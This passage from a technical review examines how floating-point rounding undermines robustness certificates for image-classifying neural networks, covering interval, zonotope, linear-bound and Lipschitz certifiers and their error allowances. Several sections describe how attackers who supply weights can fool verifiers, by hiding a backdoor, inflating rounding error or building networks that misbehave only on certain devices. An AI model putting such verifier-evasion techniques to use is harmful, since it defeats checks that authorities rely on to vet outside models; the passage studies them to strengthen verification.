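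Their method uses inputs that barely qualify for a certificate. They darkened a test image until the verifier's answer was about to change from "robust" to "not robust". At that brightness, the smallest margin within ε is positive in real arithmetic but can be smaller than the rounding error. They then searched within ε for an input that the implementation classified differently. They also proved that such borderline inputs exist for any continuous network that is robust at some input and does not put every input in the same class.

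With 32 images from each dataset and five implementations, there were 320 cases. The search succeeded in 82 of them:

| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default convolution | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd convolution | 7 | 25 |

Certificates were contradicted most often with Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors. The researchers tuned every image to be borderline, so the overall rate of 26% does not measure how common false certificates are. In some of the other 238 cases, the search failed because the verifier ran out of time before it got close enough to the boundary, so those cases are not evidence of safety.

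The experiment also does not separate rounding in the network from rounding in the verifier. The network ran in float32 and the solver in float64, but solvers also introduce errors, and Jia and Rinard allowed for an error of 3 × 10^-6 in the verifier's result. The certificates were false for the deployed execution regardless of which computation caused the discrepancy.

CROWN, which uses looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so it gave no false certificates for the darkened images. The looser bounds no longer prevented false certificates when Jia and Rinard could choose the network's design and weights. They built a small network that CROWN certified and found counterexamples in all five implementations.

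They warn against verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the discrepancy can be much larger than that margin in some networks. An exact solver would not be enough either, since its results apply only to a network that also runs exactly. They suggest quantising the network so coarsely that rounding to the nearest permitted value removes every numerical error.

### Testing a certifier that does not round

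A certifier that James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray published in 2025 avoids rounding in its own computation by calculating Lipschitz constants and checking the condition margin > L · ε in exact fractions. Its code is formally verified. L usually overstates how fast the margin can fall, which might leave enough slack to absorb the network's rounding errors too.

Murray tested this on the three float32 models from the certifier's original evaluation. The models ran with every operation rounded to nearest, and a separate check in exact arithmetic confirmed each counterexample. The first search started from test images and moved towards the decision boundary, allowing any inputs the format can represent. It stopped after finding 30 counterexamples per model. Murray repeated it in two other formats:

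| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | about 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |
| float32 | about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| float64 | about 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

Being conservative therefore does not guarantee that the certifier is sound for the deployed execution. But two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 (about 0.004) apart. The float32 radii are at least about 2,000 times smaller, so none of these false certificates involves a pair of ordinary 8-bit images.

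The second search covered the case that matters to a user, starting at each certified test image and looking for another 8-bit image within the standard radius that the float32 model classified differently. It found none for any of the three models.

A short calculation explains why. A false certificate requires

rounding error at x + rounding error at x' ≥ (margin at x − L · ε) + (L · ε − actual fall in the margin)

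The first bracket is the slack with which x passed the check, and the second is the amount by which the bound Lε exceeds the real margin's fall. With a margin of 2.0, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the slack is 0.5. If the real margin falls by 0.9, rather than the 1.5 the bound allows, the second bracket adds 0.6. The two rounding errors would then have to total at least 1.1 to make the certificate false, far more than an ordinary float32 model of this size produces.

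For the third search, Murray changed the models to make rounding errors large. The changed models add a constant of a million or more inside the network and subtract its effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two nearly cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In float32, adjacent numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the network loses much of the detail that distinguishes the classes. For MNIST, this made the deviation about a million times larger.

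| Model | Standard radius | Refuted certificates, original model | Refuted certificates, altered model | Share of the altered model's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

These test images and the misclassified images near them all have 8-bit pixels. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples. An accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the altered MNIST model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the other two models lost less than two percentage points.

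### How much the gap matters

For ordinary float32 models, the gap looks negligible. None of these studies found a false certificate for an unaltered test image at a fixed standard radius on a normally trained network. Jia and Rinard did refute certificates at a standard radius, 0.1 per pixel on MNIST, but only after adjusting an image's brightness in steps as fine as one part in ten million. This assessment is based on Murray's calculation, which gives good reason to expect few failures, and on a search that found none. The search was incomplete, covered only three fully connected networks, and assumed standard rounding, which tensor cores do not follow.

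An attacker who supplies a network's weights can exploit the gap, which matters to an authority or company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outside model. Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor from a verifier, and Murray's altered models received false certificates for ordinary test images. Szász and colleagues went further, building networks whose behaviour depends on the device. All these networks were built for the purpose, so they show what an attacker can do but not what ordinary training is likely to produce.

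Concern about low precision is plausible but less well tested. The largest float16 radius that Murray found, 0.009, is only 16 to 33 times smaller than the standard radii, but the search at standard radii used only float32. Murray's float16 models also rounded every operation to float16, while much real hardware adds float16 products in higher precision, with smaller errors.

A certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot tell the safe models from the unsafe ones because it does not measure their rounding errors. Murray's newer certifier bounds these errors, and it rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false.

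## Interval bounds with outward rounding

A certifier can use interval arithmetic to prevent its own rounding from producing false certificates, without using exact fractions, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The same intervals can describe an input that an attacker may change, so one pass through the network accounts for both the attack and the certifier's rounding. Interval methods cover the device's rounding only under certain conditions.

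### One layer in numbers

Take a layer with two inputs, two neurons and no biases. The input is (0.5, 0.2), and an attacker may change each entry by up to 0.1, so z₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and z₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The neurons compute

a = 0.75 z₁ − 0.52 z₂

b = 0.35 z₁ − 0.95 z₂

Suppose the certifier computes with two significant decimal digits. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends of an interval, and ReLU acts on each end separately.

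| Step | Neuron a | Neuron b |
|---|---|---|
| First product | [0.30, 0.45] | [0.14, 0.21] |
| Second product, before rounding | [−0.156, −0.052] | [−0.285, −0.095] |
| Second product, rounded outwards | [−0.16, −0.052] | [−0.29, −0.095] |
| Sum, before rounding | [0.14, 0.398] | [−0.15, 0.115] |
| Sum, rounded outwards | [0.14, 0.40] | [−0.15, 0.12] |
| After ReLU | [0.14, 0.40] | [0, 0.12] |

If these are the scores of two classes, the margin of class a is at least 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02, so no allowed input changes the class. Without rounding, the same calculation gives 0.029. Outward rounding lowers this bound by about a third here, but in float32 it would change only about the eighth decimal place.

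### Two matrix products per layer

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. A layer then turns them into

μ' = Wμ + b

r' = |W| r

In the example, the centres are 0.271 and −0.015 and the radii are 0.127 and 0.13, which gives the exact ranges [0.144, 0.398] and [−0.145, 0.115]. The centre-radius form takes two matrix products per layer, while working with lower and upper ends takes four. Bounding a whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

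Ordinary matrix software rounds both products to nearest, so the computed interval can be slightly too narrow. Standard libraries do not let a program choose the rounding direction. Müller, Serre and colleagues wrote their own matrix multiplication for their verifier GPUPoly (*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, 2020). Keeping the bounds sound under floating-point arithmetic doubled the memory and more than doubled the number of operations.

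Another verifier, PyRAT, rounds outwards only on CPUs, because PyTorch, which it uses on GPUs, offers no control over rounding. Frequently changing the CPU's rounding mode also takes time. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested PyRAT on nine small problems with a five-minute limit for each. The version with outward rounding finished one, while the GPU version finished three and got two wrong.

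### How intervals lose correlations

Rounding is usually a minor cause of wide intervals. A bigger one is the decorrelation effect described earlier, in which interval arithmetic forgets that two numbers depend on the same input. An example network from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, illustrates the problem. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

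p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

s = p + q

Both p and q lie between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives s a range of 0 to 4. But s can't reach 4, because p reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and q only when x₂ is −1; the true maximum of s is 2.

In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues present DeepZ, a verifier that tracks such dependencies with zonotopes. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1 that different neurons can share. With x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, the inputs to the two ReLUs are e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂.

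Weighted sums keep this form exactly, apart from rounding. A ReLU whose input range, from l to u, includes negative and positive values does not. DeepZ encloses its graph in a parallelogram and adds a new noise symbol:

ReLU(x) = λx + c + c · e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and c = −u · l/(2(u − l))

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and c are both 0.5. This gives

p = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃

q = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₄

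s = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄

The symbol e₂ cancels, and s lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is tighter than before, but the lower bound is looser because the parallelogram includes negative values that ReLU never produces.

DeepPoly (2019) gives each neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound. For an uncertain ReLU, the upper bound is the line λ(x − l), and the lower bound is either 0 or x, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two bounds. In the example, p is at most 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and q is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding these gives s ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

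| Method | Range of s |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0 to 2 |
| Plain intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | 0 to 3 |

CROWN also uses linear bounds, and its full version is as precise as DeepPoly, according to Müller and colleagues.

Correlations also matter when the certifier compares scores. In the rest of the example network, the two scores are s + t + 1 and t, where t is another neuron. Plain interval arithmetic gives them ranges of 1 to 7 and 0 to 2, which overlap. But their difference is s + 1, which is always at least 1. Gowal and colleagues subtract the scores inside the last layer's weight matrix before they compute any bounds for that layer. Plain intervals are then enough to prove that the first class wins.

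### What tighter bounds cost

The time DeepZ spends on each ReLU grows in proportion to the number of noise symbols, and every uncertain ReLU adds one. Larger radii make more ReLUs uncertain, so verification takes longer. For a convolutional MNIST network with about 35,000 neurons, trained for robustness, DeepZ took 5 seconds per image at a per-pixel radius of 0.1 and proved 97% of the robustness properties. At a radius of 0.3, it took 17 seconds and proved 37%.

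DeepPoly rewrites each neuron's bounds in terms of the previous layer, repeating this until the bounds depend only on the input. It does this for every layer, so a network with n layers of N neurons takes on the order of n² · N³ operations.

GPUPoly computes the same bounds on a GPU. It skips the many zero weights in convolutions and stops refining the bounds for a ReLU once the sign of its input is certain. For an MNIST network with 88,000 neurons, the median time fell from 271 to 0.27 seconds.

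*Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) measures the width of the output intervals that different methods produce. The table gives the results for a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons.

| Method | Output width, inputs 0.02 wide | Output width, inputs 0.1 wide | Processor time | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1,089 | 5,385 | 58 ms | 0.9 ms |
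| Separate lower and upper linear bounds | 124 | 2,260 | 11,100 ms | 6.4 ms |
| Zonotopes | 9.4 | 843 | 93 ms | 3.5 ms |
| One linear expression, with a new variable per uncertain ReLU | 1.2 | 4.9 | 92 ms | 4.6 ms |

These separate linear bounds are simpler than DeepPoly's, since the lower bound for an uncertain ReLU is always 0. The last two methods enclose ReLU in the same parallelogram, so they should give equal widths in exact arithmetic. The 170-fold difference at the wider inputs probably comes from the implementation, and the last row needs an independent check. For narrow inputs, zonotopes still perform far better than plain intervals, at less than twice the processor time.

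### Rounding terms in the tighter methods

The coefficients in a zonotope or a linear bound also need rounding. DeepZ stores each coefficient as an interval, rounds its ends outwards, and adds error terms from a method that Antoine Miné published in 2004. When the certifier adds two intervals, each one contributes an extra error of up to 2^-23 of its size in float32, or 2^-52 in float64. The certifier also adds an error as large as the smallest positive number in the format. DeepPoly also uses interval coefficients and extra error terms. GPUPoly follows Miné's method by moving every term of a sum to the next representable number in the safe direction.

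These terms are meant to cover the device's rounding as well as the certifier's. Müller and colleagues say that GPUPoly captures every result possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution. ERAN's developers describe their software package, which includes DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly, as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the optimisation solver that two of its methods use.

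Other verifiers do less to account for rounding errors. According to Szász and colleagues, MN-BaB only adds a small constant in certain places, and the CROWN family's software ignores rounding.

### When the device adds in another order

Szász and colleagues dispute that any of these methods covers every order. They consider the simplest possible case, a sum of fixed numbers that no attacker can change. There are no correlations to track, so linear bounds reduce to plain intervals, and zonotopes reduce to intervals with the extra error terms. A gap in this case therefore affects all of them. The researchers prove the following:

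- An interval computed with outward rounding contains the exact sum, whatever order the certifier uses.
- It also contains the device's result if the device adds in the same order and format. A certifier that followed the order with the smallest possible result would therefore have a safe lower bound for every order.
- If the device may use any order, there are sums for which an interval computed in one order misses a result that the device can produce in another.
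- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result, so sorting does not solve the problem.
- The extra error terms from the 2004 method do not remove the gap.

An interval computed with outward rounding can exclude a device's result if the device adds the same numbers in a different order. For the float32 sum of 1, 1 and 2^24, a certifier that adds the ones first gets 2 and then 2^24 + 2. Both results are exact, so its interval is the single number 2^24 + 2. A device that starts with 2^24 and adds 1 twice rounds back to 2^24 each time, so its result lies outside the interval.

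Sorting the terms before adding them fails for 2^24 and three copies of 1.25. The exact sum is 2^24 + 3.75, but float32 gives 2^24 + 6 when adding from largest to smallest and 2^24 + 4 when adding from smallest to largest.

Szász and colleagues show that the extra error terms are not enough by using a sum of 2^24 and nine ones. A device that starts with 2^24 and adds the ones in turn stays at 2^24. A certifier that adds the ones first gets a lower bound of 2^24 + 8, which the error terms reduce to no less than 2^24 + 2, still above the device's result. They did not test GPUPoly, but its rule has the same weakness, because moving each of the ten terms to its lower neighbour still gives a lower bound of 2^24 + 6.

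Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the summation order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. The evidence is a proof from 2000 that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs. The conjecture may well be true, but a certifier needs only a number guaranteed to be no larger than the minimum, and the dot-product bound that holds for every order provides one with little computation.

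### What the verifiers missed

Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers on altered versions of an MNIST network. These networks behave normally in some environments and misclassify nearly everything in others. In the precision case, behaviour depends on whether the device uses float32 or float64. In three ordering cases of increasing difficulty, it depends on the order of addition.

The researchers ran the ordering cases in eight environments, covering every combination of two software frameworks, a CPU or GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. The easiest case behaved incorrectly in five of them. With PyTorch on the GPU, its accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of 10.

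The table shows which verifiers detected the bad behaviour on the first 100 test images.

| Verifier | How it bounds values | Precision | Ordering, easy | Ordering, medium | Ordering, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | intervals, then an optimisation solver | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | linear bounds | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN, three configurations | linear bounds | missed | caught | missed | missed |
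| GCP-CROWN | linear bounds | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly and RefinePoly | linear bounds with rounding terms | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| DeepZ and RefineZono | zonotopes with rounding terms | missed | caught | caught | missed |

When a verifier missed the behaviour, it typically certified 94% to 97% of the images, about as many as for the unaltered network. MIPVerify and MN-BaB detected the easy case by luck, because their calculations happened to trigger the bad behaviour. The four verifiers with rounding terms may also have detected the medium case by luck, either because their intervals are wider or because they added in a convenient order.

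The precision result matters most in practice. Nearly all the verifiers ran in float64, while networks commonly run in float32 or lower precision, and none of the verifiers accounted for the device's format. The hard ordering case is more theoretical, because it caused no problems in any of the eight environments. It is a flaw in a verifier only if the certificate is supposed to hold for every order.

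### Three ways to cover the device

Szász and colleagues suggest following the device's arithmetic exactly and mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, but they do not offer a verifier that closes the gap. A certifier can also add an error bound that holds for every order of operations. Each approach needs different assumptions.

| Approach | What it assumes about the device | Price |
|---|---|---|
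| Follow the device's order, precision and rounding exactly | One known order that never changes, and known rounding rules | New certificates whenever the batch size, software or chip changes the order |
| Use fixed-point arithmetic | Accumulators that cannot overflow, and a known rounding rule for each shift | Quantised weights and suitable hardware |
| Add an error bound valid for every order | A known precision, standard rounding of every operation, and no overflow | Wider intervals, which become useless for long sums in float16 |

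The error bound fits easily into the centre-and-radius form. If the device's inputs to a layer lie within r of μ, they are at most |μ| + r in size. For a layer with n inputs, the new radius is

r' = |W| · (r + γ_(n+1) · (|μ| + r)) + u · |b|

plus a tiny term for underflow. This still takes two matrix products per layer. The certifier has to round its own calculation outwards, but it does not need to know the device's order.

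The bound also covers the sums on which the verifiers' methods failed. For the sum of 1, 1 and 2^24, it allows an error of slightly more than 2, so the lower end falls just below 2^24. For the sum of 2^24 and nine ones, it allows slightly more than 9, which is just enough.

In float32, outward rounding widens the intervals only slightly. For a layer with 512 inputs, γ_(n+1) is about 3.1 × 10^-5. If the input intervals have centres of 0.5 and radii of 0.01, the output intervals become 0.16% wider, ignoring the bias. If the device accumulates in float16, they become more than fifteen times as wide.

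The third approach assumes standard rounding, which tensor cores do not use. A certifier that follows the device exactly can handle tensor cores, but only if it accurately models how they cut off bits. It also cannot follow the order of additions exactly where atomic additions change that order from run to run.

### A solver that rounds outwards throughout

Interval bounds alone are incomplete, because they can be too wide to prove a true property. Verifiers often handle these cases with an optimisation solver, which reintroduces ordinary floating-point errors. In July 2026 Tsao and Talbot presented JET, a GPU solver that uses outward-rounded intervals throughout its search.

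JET treats verification as a continuous constraint problem. Each neuron is a variable with an interval of possible values, and each operation in the network is an equation that links variables. The solver looks for a counterexample as follows:

1. Start with the box of allowed inputs and require the network's answer to be wrong.
2. Use each equation in both directions to shrink the intervals. For x = y + z, the range of y + z limits x, and the range of x − z limits y.
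3. If an interval becomes empty, discard the box, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, run the network at the centre of the box. If the answer is wrong there, report a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the box in half along its widest input and repeat, down to a width of 10^-6.

If the solver discards every box, the property holds. If a box reaches the minimum width without an answer, the result is "unknown". JET works backwards from the wrong answer, which gives it information that most linear-bound methods do not use. Unlike optimisation solvers, it also needs no binary variable for each ReLU.

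Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine networks from a benchmark in the 2025 international verification competition. Each network had one hidden layer, and the time limit was five minutes.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET, processor or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| PyRAT, processor with outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
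| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT, processor or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou, processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |

JET's two correct answers were both counterexamples, so it did not prove any network safe in this test. The comparison also does not show that rounding caused the other verifiers' errors. Tsao and Talbot had turned off the quick counterexample searches that several of these tools normally run first. In the competition, with those searches on, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave no wrong answers on this benchmark.

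JET's intervals enclose the network's output in real arithmetic, so the output computed on a device can fall outside them. The sum of 1, 1 and 2^24 is therefore a counterexample for JET too, unless JET adds the terms in the same order as the device or includes a bound on the device's error.

### Training networks for narrow intervals

Plain intervals work much better on networks trained for them. Gowal and colleagues compute worst-case scores during training, using the lower end of the correct class's interval and the upper ends of the others. The training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the loss on these worst-case scores. They start with the ordinary loss alone and a radius of zero, then gradually increase the radius and raise the weight of the worst-case loss to one half. Training is unstable without such a schedule.

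The method reduced the best verified error for a single network from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 per pixel, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues measured these rates with an exact solver, so the rates do not measure how much plain intervals alone could certify.

Results from Müller and colleagues show how such training affects bounds that are fast to compute. They compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, a faster but looser combination of interval and linear bounds that does not account for rounding. Counts in the table are out of 10,000 images.

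| Network | Radius per pixel | Classified correctly | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| MNIST, trained with CROWN-IBP | 3/10 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 7,082 | 5,450 | 5,588 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |

After this training, interval bounds certify nearly as many images as GPUPoly in less than a tenth of the time. However, the training lowers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). The loss is small on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the networks classify only 71% and 45% of unaltered images correctly, while ordinary convolutional networks exceed 95%. These networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures describe early certified training, not the current best.

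Training for narrow intervals should also reduce the extra width needed to cover the device's rounding errors. In the formula for the new radius, the matrix |W| multiplies both the old radius and the rounding term, so weights that keep the intervals narrow also limit how much rounding error builds up from layer to layer.

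## Lipschitz certificates that account for rounding

Interval methods carry ranges through every layer for each new image. A Lipschitz certifier computes a limit on how fast each margin can change once per network, and certifying an image then takes a few operations for each competing class. The method is fast enough to use while a system is running, and simple enough that researchers have formally verified a program that implements it.

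### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Let m(x) be the margin between the predicted class and one competing class at input x. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for m if, for any two inputs x and x',

|m(x) − m(x')| ≤ L · ‖x − x'‖

If x' lies within ε of x, the margin at x' is therefore at least m(x) − L · ε. If m(x) > L · ε, the margin stays positive everywhere within ε, so the competing class cannot have the highest score. A certificate requires this for every competing class.

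To find a valid L, follow the difference between two inputs through the network. The hidden layers stretch it by at most the product of their spectral norms, as explained earlier. In the last layer, the margin between classes i and j changes by the dot product of w_i − w_j with the remaining difference, where w_i and w_j are the two classes' rows of weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gives

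L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖w_i − w_j‖

with one spectral norm for each hidden layer. In the three-layer example used earlier for the deviation bound, the two hidden layers have norm 1.25 and the last rows differ by a vector of length 1.768, so L is 2.762. At the input (0.8, 0.6), the real-arithmetic margin is 2.485, and the certified radius is 2.485/2.762, or 0.900.

Multiplying the norms usually makes L too large. Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson reduced this problem in 2021 by including the Lipschitz constants in training. Their method adds an extra class that scores highest whenever the margin is too small for a certificate, so the network learns to keep its margins large relative to L. After training, the user can discard the extra class.

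### A certifier with verified code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make Leino's certification software issue false certificates. Two were programming errors and the third came from rounding:

- When all of a network's scores were equal, the software certified the input at any radius, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary.
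- When a layer's weights were small, a mistake in rescaling made its norm come out too low.
- When the weights were close to the smallest normal float32 number, the Lipschitz constants rounded to zero and every input passed.

The rescaling mistake is easy to exploit. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the last, which hardly changes what the network computes. The software then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found misclassified neighbours within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

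They therefore wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny checks a proof that whenever the program outputs "certified" for an input, the network, computed in real arithmetic, gives the same class to every input within ε of it. Certifying an image in exact fractions takes about 8 milliseconds. Most of that time must be reading and printing, since the check itself takes only a few operations per class.

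### Bounding spectral norms from above

Leino's software estimates the spectral norm of a matrix M by power iteration, which starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and measures how much M stretches the result. M cannot stretch any vector by more than the norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. A certifier that stops early uses a value of L that is too small, even if its arithmetic is exact.

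Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced a method that approaches the norm from above. It relies on two facts. The norm of MᵀM is the square of the norm of M, and the norm of any matrix is at most its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The method works as follows:

1. Start with M₀ = M.
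2. Compute M₁ = M₀ᵀM₀, then M₂ = M₁ᵀM₁, and so on.
3. After t steps, take the Frobenius norm of M_t and then its square root t times.

Each squaring makes the largest stretch factor more dominant, so the Frobenius norm exceeds the spectral norm by less and less. For a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 2 and the other by 1.6, the spectral norm is 2, and the two methods give:

| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
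|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.811 | 2.561 |
| 1 | 1.893 | 2.179 |
| 2 | 1.948 | 2.039 |
| 3 | 1.977 | 2.003 |

Gram iteration gives a valid bound after every step. It converges almost quadratically, so the number of correct digits nearly doubles with each step once the bound is close.

The entries would soon become enormous, so Tobler and colleagues divide each new matrix by its Frobenius norm and truncate the entries to 16 decimal places. They bound the truncation error and add this bound when they undo the scaling. The program computes square roots with Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x, so the method does not underestimate the root.

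These guaranteed bounds only slightly reduce the number of images certified. On an MNIST network trained by Leino's method, the verified certifier accepted 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified software. The difference was 0.05 percentage points on Fashion MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10.

Computing the bounds was slow. It took 17 minutes for the MNIST network, about 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Murray reduced the CIFAR-10 time to 19.5 seconds on a laptop by running Gram iteration in float64. After each matrix product, the algorithm uses the dot-product bound to calculate an allowance for rounding error and adds it to the result, so the final number is still an upper bound. The certifier does the rest of its calculation in exact fractions.

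The change of number format probably accounts for only part of this speed-up. Tobler and colleagues always compute MᵀM, which has 3,072 rows and columns for the first CIFAR-10 layer. A matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so Murray's version can use the smaller product MMᵀ, with 512 rows and columns. Every later multiplication for that layer takes 216 times less arithmetic.

### Why the deployed network needs another check

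All of this concerns the real-arithmetic network. The same derivation fails for the deployed execution, because rounding makes its output jump. The earlier example, a float32 network that adds 2^24 to its input and then subtracts 2^24, has a real-arithmetic Lipschitz constant of 1. On the device, the input 1 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 is a tie that rounds down. The next float32 number, 1 + 2^-23, is just past the tie, so the sum rounds up to 2^24 + 2 and the output is 2.

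The input moved by about 0.0000001 and the output by 2, a ratio of nearly 17 million. A number format has finitely many values, so a largest such ratio exists, but it is far too large to certify anything at a useful radius. It also reflects the size of the rounding steps more than the behaviour of the network.

Murray therefore keeps the real-arithmetic Lipschitz constant and bounds the rounding separately. The proof is a sharper version of the earlier argument with a deviation bound d. It crosses from the reported margin to the real one at x, moves to x' in real arithmetic, and crosses back to the device's margin at x'. The first crossing costs at most E_centre, a bound on the margin's rounding error at x. The second costs at most E_ball, a bound that holds at every input within ε. The device therefore keeps its answer if, for every competing class,

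reported margin − L · ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L = 5 and ε = 0.3 again, and that E_centre = 0.10 and E_ball = 0.12. A reported margin of 2.0 leaves 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.22 = 0.28, so the image gets a certificate. An image with a margin of 1.6 passes the real-arithmetic check, since 1.6 is greater than 1.5, but fails this one by 0.12. It may still be robust on the device, because both error bounds assume the worst case.

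Both errors come from the deviation recursion described earlier. E_centre starts from the length of x, and E_ball starts from that length plus ε, so E_ball is slightly larger. The recursion covers the hidden layers, and a separate bound on each margin covers the last layer. The overflow check must also pass for every input within ε of x.

In the three-layer example, accounting for float16 rounding reduces the largest radius that passes from 0.900 in real arithmetic to 0.876. E_centre is about 0.025, and E_ball is about 0.040 at the reduced radius. In float32, the reduction would appear only in the sixth decimal place.

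### Tightening the errors with a float64 run

Worst-case bounds can be many times larger than the actual rounding error, as in the earlier example, where the factor was forty. When engineers evaluate a network on a test set before deployment, they have time to run each image a second time in float64. Murray uses this second run to tighten both error terms.

At x itself, the float64 run shows how far the float32 execution has drifted. The deviation at the last hidden layer is at most

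(distance between the float32 and float64 outputs) + (worst-case bound for float64)

The second term is tiny, so this value is very close to the true deviation. It replaces the worst-case value in E_centre. The rounding of the last layer still gets a worst-case bound.

The same measurement cannot replace the deviation in E_ball, because that term covers more inputs than the certifier can run. However, each layer adds rounding error proportional to the length of its input vector, and the worst-case recursion often overestimates that length. The float64 run measures the length at x, and at any x' within ε of x, the length can be larger by at most ε times the product of the preceding layers' norms.

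For instance, the three-layer network turns the input (−0.6, 0.8) into vectors of length 0.85 and then 1.42. Within 0.1 of this input, the lengths are at most 0.98 and 1.58, while the worst-case recursion allows 1.88 and 2.84. The shorter lengths almost halve the new rounding error from the second layer on.

If these measurements reduced E_centre to 0.03 and E_ball to 0.05 in the illustration above, the image with a margin of 1.6 would pass by 0.02.

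### What the rounding allowance costs

Murray tested the method on the three networks from the original certifier and on new ones, including two for EMNIST, an extension of MNIST with handwritten letters. All have fully connected layers and run in float32. On MNIST, the worst-case rounding allowance lowered the share of test images with a certificate from 95.74% in real arithmetic to 95.50%. The share fell from 83.65% to 82.16% on Fashion MNIST and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Measurement raised the CIFAR-10 share back to 32.95%.

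These shares include certified images that the network classifies wrongly. The next table gives verified robust accuracy, which excludes them. The times are for one image on a laptop processor, without the norm computation.

| Network | Radius ε | Real arithmetic | Float32, worst-case errors | Float32, with measurements | Time, worst-case errors | Time, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
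| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 2.0 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 3.8 ms | 9.0 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 5.7 ms | 14.3 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 3.5 ms | 8.0 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 7.7 ms | 16.4 ms |

The number format matters more than any refinement of the bound. On every network, the check certified the same images in float64 as in real arithmetic. It certified none of the standard test images in float16, with or without measurement. For networks as small as these, running the deployed model in float64 would recover every lost certificate, if the device has the resources to do so.

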